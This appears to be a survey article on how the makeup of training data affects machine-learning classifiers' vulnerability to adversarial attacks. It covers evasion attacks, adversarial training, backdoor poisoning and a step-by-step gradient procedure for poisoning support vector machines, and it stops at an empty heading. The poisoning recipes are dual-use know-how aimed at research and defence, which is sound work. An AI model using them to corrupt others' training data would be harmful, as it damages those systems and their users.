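# How the composition of training data affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks

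## Terms, threat models and measurements

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by tampering with either its inputs or its training data. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli trace research on such attacks back to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. A few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a simple filter and leave it readable. The field grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in networks that recognise images.

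How vulnerable a model is to an attack depends on the model's design, the attack, and the composition of the training set. Composition here means how many examples the set contains, which sources they come from and in what proportions, how many are mislabeled or duplicated, and whether anyone planted examples in it.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Its developer collects a training set of examples, each labeled with the correct class. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has millions or far more. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on a given example. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss on the training set. The developer then tests the model on examples kept out of training. Clean accuracy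 is the share of these unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

This research often uses three public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The contents of these collections stay fixed, which makes results easy to compare but hides any effect the contents have on vulnerability.

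An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who altered photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, had classified correctly. A person could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could barely read them, accuracy was still 51%. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed against the particular model, reduced accuracy to zero.

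### Attacks on the model and attacks on the data

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and presents the trained model with adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. The earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, six years before the better-known poisoning of support vector machines.

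Some attackers poison training data to make the model perform badly overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on a spam filter. The planted training emails were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block legitimate mail too. This kind of damage lowers clean accuracy, and a developer who monitors that measure will usually notice it.

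A targeted poisoning attack is harder to spot because it aims to cause errors on only one or a few chosen inputs and leaves performance elsewhere mostly intact. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, if enough training pictures of stop signs with a small sticker are labelled "speed limit", the model will tend to classify any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign and other stop signs correctly. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker has to poison the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

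Poisoners do not always control the labels. For instance, the developer of a malware detector may accept files from strangers but take the labels from antivirus software. This is one reason researchers study clean-label poison, which consists of harmful training examples whose labels look correct to a person checking them.

Two questions about training data are easy to confuse. The first is what an attacker can gain by changing the data. The second is how ordinary differences in the data, which nobody introduced to do harm, affect a model's vulnerability to later evasion attacks. These differences include the amount and source of the data, label noise (unintentionally wrong labels) and class imbalance (unequal numbers of examples per class). *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on the second question and, like much of the literature, uses "adversarial attack"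 to mean evasion alone. Evidence about one question carries over poorly to the other. For instance, the damage from fifty examples that an attacker has optimised is a poor guide to what fifty random mistakes would do.

### Measuring an attack

Without a limit on the attacker, evasion would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Experimenters therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attack may make. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes, one per pixel value, into a single size. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

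On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means an attacker may change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The common L2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5. Percentages measured under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable.

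Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. These models average 87.49% accuracy on clean inputs and 53.44% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

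Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used: a stronger attack can lower it, and a poorly designed one leaves it too high. The paper that introduced *RobustBench* gives this as the reason for a common test, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to them. Testing at a single attack budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing attack strength, because the model that is more accurate with no attack may be less accurate under a strong one.

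Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, which has to be specified. If the aim is any wrong answer, and the rate counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, a model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of 50%. The rate is usually lower if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. For a backdoor, it is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

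### A linear classifier, worked through

The smallest change that fools a model is hard to compute for a neural network and easy for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total:

f(x) = w·x + b

A linear classifier puts inputs with a positive score in one class and inputs with a negative score in the other, with the boundary where the score is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives formulas for the shortest distance from an input to this boundary. In L2, the distance is the size of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights w. For an input with two values, a score of 1 and w = (3, 4), the norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. The change that reaches the boundary is (−0.12, −0.16), in the direction opposite to w. In L-infinity, the divisor is the sum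 of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14, and the attacker reaches the boundary by lowering both values by that amount. An L-infinity budget of 0.15 is therefore enough to flip this input, but a budget of 0.1 is not.

This has little effect with two input values, but images have hundreds or thousands. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many changes too small to notice individually add up to a large change in the score, because moving each of n values by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. If m is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, two pixels shift the score by 0.01, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit shift it by almost 4.

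Training determines w, so w depends on the composition of the training set. For example, a very simple learning rule averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer. If the positive examples average (3, 4) and the negative ones (0, 0), the rule produces exactly the weights above, with b = −12.5, and the input (1.5, 2.25) has a score of 1 and lies 0.2 from the boundary. If one in twenty of the examples labelled negative are typical positives that an annotator mislabelled, the negative average shifts to (0.15, 0.2), and the boundary moves to within 0.075 of the same input. The model still classifies the input correctly, but an attacker needs well under half the former perturbation budget. Inputs on the other side of the boundary end up farther from it by the same amount, so the model has not become weaker everywhere. In a neural network,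 the effect of wrong labels is much less regular and can be found only by experiment.

### Two standard attacks and a standard defence

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, treats a neural network as if it were linear near the input. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the model more wrong, and then moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the harmful direction:

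x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and a single step with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of a single large one. After each step, it moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if the input has left the budget, then recomputes the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the attack from random points within the budget, up to 100,000 times for a single image, and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients are unlikely to do much better. This experimental evidence does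 not rule out rare, more damaging changes that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence: the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem in two layers,

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to the input. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. Their wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after normal training. Adversarial training gave a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The choice of attack during training matters too. Networks that trained only against the fast gradient sign method at large budgets overfitted to it and had no robustness to projected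 gradient descent.

### What the attacker knows

Both gradient attacks assume a white-box attacker, one who can inspect the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. The many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the kind of model but not its parameters, are often called grey-box.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model trains their own model for the same task, called a surrogate, crafts adversarial examples on it, and uses them against the target. Transfer attacks are generally weaker than white-box attacks, by an amount that depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of projected gradient descent against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% when they crafted the attack on the network itself and 64.2% when they used an independently trained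 copy. With a surrogate of the same design trained only on unaltered images, it was 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy.

The surrogate's training data also matters. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013 by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained two networks of different designs on one half, and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. They then crafted adversarial examples on each network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and tried them on the other networks. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the examples caused error rates of 98% and 96%, depending on the direction of transfer. Between the two networks with the same design but different halves, the rates were 43% and 27%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. The networks were small, the task was easy, and the pattern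 was less clear with the original, smaller changes. Still, changing the training images hindered the attack more than changing the design did in this test, which suggests that an attacker who can get the target's training data has a real advantage.

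## Why the effect of training data has been little studied

Little of the research on adversarial attacks involves changing a model's training data and then attacking the model, as the 2013 test with two halves of MNIST did. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote that they knew of no earlier work on how a dataset's properties affect attacks and defences. There was a little, including a detailed study from 2019.

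### Counting the papers

The best evidence on how much work exists comes from a literature search that Xiong and colleagues ran in May 2023. Google Scholar returned more than 30,000 matches, so they kept only papers from leading conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security. That left 4,359 papers, of which only 71 examined how properties of the data affect robustness to evasion. They found six more in the reference lists of those papers, for a total of 77.

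By contrast, 44.2% of the papers concerned evasion but concentrated on features, models or training algorithms, roughly 27 for each paper about data. This ratio is approximate because it depends on the search terms, but the gap is too wide for different terms to close. The 77 papers that qualified also come from few venues. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published 25 of them. None of the 279 candidates from the four big security conferences qualified, nor did any of the 87 from the main computational linguistics conference.

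Xiong and colleagues sort the findings under eight properties of data:

| Property | Meaning | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many training examples there are, including how evenly they cover the classes | Robust accuracy takes more examples than clean accuracy |
| Dimensionality | How many values make up one input | More values give an attacker more to work with |
| Distribution | The statistical pattern of the inputs | Values that are nearly all on or off are easier to defend than values spread in a bell curve |
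| Density | How close together the examples of one class lie | Adversarial examples tend to turn up in sparse regions |
| Separation | How far apart the classes lie | Wider gaps help the defender |
| Concentration | How fast a set of inputs, such as the misclassified ones, grows when every point in it may move a little | Fast growth limits the robustness that any model can reach |
| Label quality | How correct and how specific the labels are | Wrong labels and coarse labels both hurt |
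| Domain-specific properties | Mainly image frequency, the rate at which pixel values change across a picture | Training on a mix of frequencies helps |

The papers mostly agree with one another, but their evidence is narrow. Most propose ideas about data in general but test them only on images. The results may not apply to areas such as malware detection, where many features are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount. The proofs usually assume very simple synthetic data, such as points spread evenly through a cube or grouped in two Gaussian clusters. Most papers also examine one property at a time, although real datasets differ in several at once.

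### Reasons for the gap

Researchers compare defences on the same few datasets, with fixed training sets, and this habit is also strong in neighbouring fields. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews model stealing, in which an attacker builds a copy of someone else's model. Of 47 papers examined, 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. Only eight used the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100. One of the attacks worked on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which a researcher who tested only on MNIST would have missed.

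Terminology probably played a part too. Once "adversarial attack" had come to mean evasion, poisoning became a separate field, and neither field covered ordinary differences between datasets. Xiong and colleagues excluded poisoning papers, which made up only 2.7% of what they screened, but their search terms favoured evasion, so the figure is a poor measure of how much poisoning research exists. Training data is hardly neglected if that research is counted, but there has been little work on data that nobody has tampered with.

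A more mundane obstacle is the amount of computation required. Attacking an existing network takes little computation, and Pan and Zufelt ran four attacks at four budgets against each of theirs, sixteen tests in all, with no further training. But every change to the data requires training a new network. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) needed 192 networks to study how image resolution affects vulnerability: one for each combination of four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three datasets. The random starting weights also affect the result, so a careful experimenter trains several copies of each network. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) used 20 copies of each of three designs, or 60 networks for every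 combination of pictures and task. Adversarial training requires still more computation, because every training step includes an attack that may itself take ten steps.

Retraining can also fail. Pan and Zufelt could not train a network from scratch to more than 65% accuracy on resized CIFAR-10 images. They had to start from weights learned at the normal size, which makes their comparison harder to interpret.

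Even with unlimited computing power, it is hard to change one property of a dataset without changing others. Shrinking a picture lowers its dimensionality but also removes detail that distinguishes the classes, so it is likely to reduce the separation between them too. Researchers also disagree on how to measure these properties. Some define the distance between two classes as the total movement needed to turn the examples of one into the examples of the other. Others consider only the closest examples, such as the nearest 10%. Xiong and colleagues warn that the two measures can disagree.

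### Why MNIST and ImageNet mislead

None of this would matter much if MNIST and ImageNet were typical. They are not, and they err in opposite directions.

MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that in an average MNIST image over 80% of the pixels are pure black or pure white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If the defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network, an attacker with the usual MNIST budget, an L-infinity change of 0.3, can change the rounded value of a pixel only if it started between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding removes the attacker's changes to all the other pixels.

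Tramèr and colleagues added this step to an ordinary network, with no adversarial training, and attacked it with repeated small steps of the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was at most 11.4%, compared with 10.7% for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under the strongest attack they tried at the same budget. The two attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the 6% limit on an average image holds for any attack within the budget. A defender can apparently get most of the benefit of a computationally intensive training method from one line of preprocessing, but Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple trick for ImageNet.

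The robustness is also brittle. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack reduced accuracy to 65% for both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one, although both still classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly without an attack. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced accuracy to below 50% for both.

Almost every attack on an undefended ImageNet network succeeds, so changing the training data can have little visible effect. Pan and Zufelt attacked networks trained on ImageNet images of three sizes, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 3.1%. They sensibly drew no conclusions from those runs. A smaller budget would help, as would measuring the smallest change to an image that fools each network instead of accuracy at a fixed budget.

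### Pictures altered without changing their meaning

Clean accuracy depends on whether the inputs contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. Robust accuracy also depends on how that information is laid out. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small example in which each input has d values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can flip only the inputs whose first value is within ε of 1/2, which make up a share of 2ε.

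Now let the label depend on whether the sum of all the values is above d/2. Most sums lie close to d/2, and the attacker can shift a sum by as much as dε, so the share of inputs that the attacker can flip is at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

With 784 values and ε = 0.1, that is at least 96.8%, compared with 20% when only the first value counts. Yet a perfect classifier exists in both cases, and inputs of one kind can be converted into the other without losing information.

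Ding and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real pictures. They blurred the strokes of MNIST digits to make them less starkly black and white, and did the reverse to CIFAR-10 by pushing each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

The picture is unchanged at p = 2. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, but a person can still easily recognise the digit or object. Two networks were trained on each version of the pictures, one normally and one adversarially, and both were tested on pictures altered in the same way. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

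| Pictures | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, moderate blur (filter size 5) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, strongest blur (filter size 8) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
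| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |

On CIFAR-10, going from the original images to p = 8 lowered the clean accuracy of a normally trained network by 1.7 points and raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one by almost 35 points. The gains claimed for many published defences are far smaller. For rounded MNIST, Ding and colleagues used a training method that yields guarantees, and proved that no attack within the budget can cause the resulting network to exceed 3% error on the test set. On the original digits, the same method could guarantee only an error below 37.7%.

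A dataset can be harder to classify but easier to defend. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST reached 92.7% clean accuracy with normal training and 65.3% robust accuracy with adversarial training. When Ding and colleagues reduced the same pictures to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. When they lightened or darkened CIFAR-10 pictures, as a different camera setting might, robust accuracy varied widely, while the clean accuracy of normally trained networks hardly changed.

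Ding and colleagues tested two possible explanations for this effect. The first is that pixels already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. But when they let the attack push pixels beyond the normal range, robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully black-or-white ones. The second is that the changes move the classes farther apart. To test this, they lowered the contrast of rounded and original MNIST until the distances between classes matched those of blurred MNIST. At one matched distance, robust accuracy was 98.6% for the rounded digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 91.3% for the blurred ones. Distance between classes therefore correlates with robustness but cannot fully explain it, and they did not find a full explanation.

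These results do not isolate the effect of training data, because the test pictures changed along with the training pictures. Some of the measured effect must come from the attacked pictures themselves, since a rounded digit is easy to restore whatever the network learned.

### Blended pictures

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both their pictures and their tasks, which are reading digits and recognising objects. Kunhardt and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They averaged an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, pixel by pixel, so that a faint digit appeared over an animal or a vehicle. They trained some networks to name the digit in these combined pictures and others to name the object. They kept changing the pairings of digits and objects during training so that a network could not use one as a clue to the other.

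They attacked with the fast gradient sign method at strengths ε from 0 to 0.3. Since the networks started from different clean accuracies, they summarised each one by the area under its accuracy curve f, divided by its starting accuracy:

R = 1/(0.3 · f(0)) × ∫ f(ε) dε, taken from 0 to 0.3

A score of 1 means that the attack never hurts the network. In all three designs, the networks that recognised digits were more robust than those that recognised objects, except in some measurements after the first pass through the training data. The task therefore affects robustness even when the pictures are alike. The pictures also affect robustness, since networks that recognised digits in blended pictures were less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST.

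Kunhardt and colleagues attribute that second result to the greater complexity of the blended pictures, but lower contrast could explain it more simply. Averaging two pictures halves the contrast of each, so a given perturbation budget is twice as large relative to the digit. The attack was also weak, using only a single step, and a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times what researchers normally allow on CIFAR-10.

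One of their experiments did hold the test pictures fixed. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then MNIST with networks trained on MNIST alone. LeNet, an early design, became less robust, the much deeper ResNet50 hardly changed, and a simple fully connected network became more robust after long training. Earlier training on other pictures evidently has some effect, but its direction depended on the network's design, and no general rule emerges.

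### Image size and contrast

Pan and Zufelt varied contrast and size in five datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained new networks for each setting, without adversarial training.

Contrast barely affected clean accuracy on MNIST, which was 97.97% at half contrast, 98.34% at normal contrast and 98.44% at double. Under attack, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others at a budget of 2/255. Against the fast gradient sign method at 16/255, the gap was 33 points. Pan and Zufelt suggest that sharper edges make the important features easier to learn. As with the blended pictures, some of the gap must be arithmetic, because halving the contrast halves the differences between pictures while the attack budget stays the same. At the largest budget, accuracy was sometimes lower with double-contrast CIFAR-10 pictures than with the originals.

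The results for image size were less consistent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels resisted attack best in nearly every test without a defence. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on the original 32 by 32 images did best. Pan and Zufelt suspect that the 16 by 16 versions had lost too much detail to learn from, while the 64 by 64 versions gave the attacker more pixels to alter. The enlarged versions contained no new information because their extra pixels were interpolated from the originals.

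Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided that weakness by shrinking large pictures. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to trace to the program that made them. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell about sixfold for food as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated images.

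They conclude that larger inputs are easier to attack. That is true when the change is measured per pixel, but a 400 by 400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one, and the total L2 change needed for the food photographs grew by a factor of about 2.6. There is a fair reason to prefer their measure, since someone looking at the picture will probably care more about the change per pixel. But an experimenter who kept the L2 budget fixed could have reported the opposite trend from the same data.

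### How far the claim still holds

Xiong and colleagues' count stops in 2023, and researchers have since begun to fill some of the gaps they listed by studying the amount of data and class balance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on different datasets.

Other studies examine which examples a training set should contain. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a network can learn from hard examples alone under normal training but not under adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that the network memorises these examples individually, which does not help it resist attacks on new pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examines an attempt to put robustness into the data itself by rebuilding CIFAR-10 pictures around the features that a robust network relies on.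 Networks trained on the rebuilt pictures are still less robust than adversarially trained ones, apparently because the rebuilding reintroduces fragile features.

Studies of data other than images are also appearing. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) deals with event data and requires the altered events, as a group, to keep the statistical properties of the originals. Each altered event shifts those statistics more in a small dataset, so the attacker finds this requirement harder to meet. A small dataset also hurts the defender, because a detector of altered events works less well with fewer training examples. Image benchmarks that limit the change to each picture separately do not show the effect on the attacker.

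Researchers no longer ignore training data, but they still know little about how its properties interact, and they know much less about text, software and tabular records than about images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observed in 2026 that most experiments on robustness still used very small images, such as those in the old benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10.

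## Poisoning support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example on either side. Suppose each input is a single number, with negative examples at −3, −2 and −1 and positive ones at 1, 2 and 3. The SVM puts its threshold at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. If an attacker adds one example at 0.8 and labels it negative, the threshold moves to 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1. The SVM now misclassifies every positive test input between 0 and 0.9. It still classifies all seven training examples correctly, so a developer who checks only the training error will see nothing wrong.

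The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, and the planted example cut it from 1 to 0.1. The examples at that distance are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so removing the example at −3 would not change it. A single planted example can therefore have a large effect if it becomes a support vector, no matter how many ordinary examples lie farther from the boundary.

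### Soft margins and kernels

This "hard-margin" SVM has no solution if the classes overlap, as they would if the attacker planted a negative example at 1.5. The usual soft-margin version allows violations at a price. For a score f(x) = w·x + b and labels y of +1 or −1, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term keeps the margin wide. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on or beyond the correct edge of the margin and grows linearly as the example falls short of it. The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes violations.

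With C = 1, the planted example at 0.8 moves the threshold only to 0.5, because misclassifying that example adds less to the training objective than narrowing the margin would. But a single planted example at 10, labelled negative, makes the same SVM classify every input as negative.

Many tasks need a curved boundary. An SVM can produce one because its calculations use the inputs only through dot products between pairs of them, and the developer can replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score becomes

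f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where αᵢ is the weight of training example i. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe three groups of examples. Those safely beyond the margin have weight 0, those exactly on it have a weight between 0 and C, and those that violate it have weight C.

### The 2012 attack

How does an attacker find the most harmful place for a planted example when the inputs have hundreds of values? Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The attacker fixes the label of the planted example x_c, collects a separate validation set from the same source as the training data, and looks for the x_c that maximises the hinge loss on that set:

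L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here f is the score of an SVM trained with x_c included, so moving x_c changes f. The hinge loss replaces the number of errors, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Training a new SVM for every possible position would take far too long, but the attacker can calculate how a small move of the planted example will change the SVM. In the one-dimensional example, moving the planted example from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the hard-margin threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, half as far. The solution changes smoothly as long as no example passes from one of the three groups to another. Every example on the margin must satisfy yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights must satisfy Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. If x_c moves slightly, the weights of the margin examples and the constant b must change to keep these equations true, while the other weights stay at 0 or C. The attacker can find these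 changes by solving a set of linear equations.

Putting the shifts into L gives the gradient

∇L = −α_c Σₖ ( Mₖ ∂Q_sc/∂x_c + ∂Q_kc/∂x_c )

where the sum covers the validation examples with a hinge loss above zero. Q is the kernel value for a pair of examples multiplied by both their labels, and the subscripts c, k and s stand for the planted example, a validation example and the examples on the margin. The second term is the direct effect of the planted example on the score of validation example k. The first is the indirect effect through the other weights and b, with Mₖ converting one into the other. (The published formula lacks the leading minus sign, which the definition of L requires.)

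This formula depends on the position of x_c only through the gradient of the kernel, so the method works for any differentiable kernel. The method also produces an actual input, such as an image. Earlier attacks of this kind on nonlinear models produced only a point in the kernel's abstract feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn into a file or a picture.

The full procedure is short:

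1. Train an SVM on the clean training set.
2. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label. This is the first version of x_c.
3. Update the SVM to include x_c.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set and move x_c a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss barely rises.

The steps have to be small because a large one could push examples from one group to another and make the gradient wrong. The attack can also stall if x_c moves to where the SVM classifies it correctly and outside the margin, because its weight α_c then becomes 0, and so does the whole gradient. Even a successful run finds only a local maximum of the loss, so the result depends on the starting example. With a linear kernel, the loss may have no maximum because more extreme examples can keep increasing it, so the attacker has to limit how extreme x_c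 can be.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the entire training set. They admit that this is generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case. They suggest that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set from the same source, but they did not test this. Their attacker also chooses the label, which a real attacker often cannot do.

### What one planted digit did

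The first test used artificial data with two values per input. The two classes followed Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. With a linear kernel, the planted point moved to a corner of the box to which Biggio and colleagues had confined it. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a peak inside the area they examined, which was also where it caused the most classification errors.

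They then trained linear SVMs to tell apart three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. One planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack gradually changed the image to look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as. For instance, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a ring of noise.

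The attack starts from an example with a flipped label, so the error at its first step reflects the effect of one random labelling mistake. The error was much higher by the end, which means most of the damage came from the optimisation.

Planting about one image in a hundred can do serious damage, but the effect is usually smaller than the headline result. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues explain that each of these planted images was the best of five attempts from different starting points. When they did not select the best starting point and averaged over several random training sets, the attacker needed 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error rates. The results also varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets.

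### Changing only the labels

Some attackers, such as a dishonest annotator, can change labels but not inputs, so they have to choose which labels to flip. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* is an early study of this problem. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert look for the set of flips, within a given budget, that maximises the resulting classifier's error. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, and testing any one of them exactly means training another SVM. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014) therefore use heuristics, which find good sets of flips but may miss the best one. They apply these heuristics to linear and nonlinear SVMs on synthetic and real data.

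Well-chosen label flips can do a lot of harm when nobody checks the training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that an optimised label-flip attack by Paudice and colleagues multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on a spam dataset and 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset. These multiples partly reflect how low the error was before the attack, so they are a poor guide to where the attack did the most damage.

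A mislabelled example sits among examples with the other label, and *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) uses this to filter it out. The filter groups the training examples into clusters by their inputs alone, then adds each example's label, multiplied by a large constant, as an extra coordinate. In a cluster of 7s, an example labelled "1" now lies far from nearly all the others. The filter discards examples whose average distance to ten random members of their cluster is unusually high.

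Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of 0s and 1s, to which they added 25 to 125 poisoned images made with the 2012 attack. They report that Curie removed most of the poisoned images, but the 2012 attack does nothing to evade a filter. Curie also depends on poisoned examples being a small minority in their cluster, which an attacker who knows about the filter could try to change.

### Filters with a guarantee

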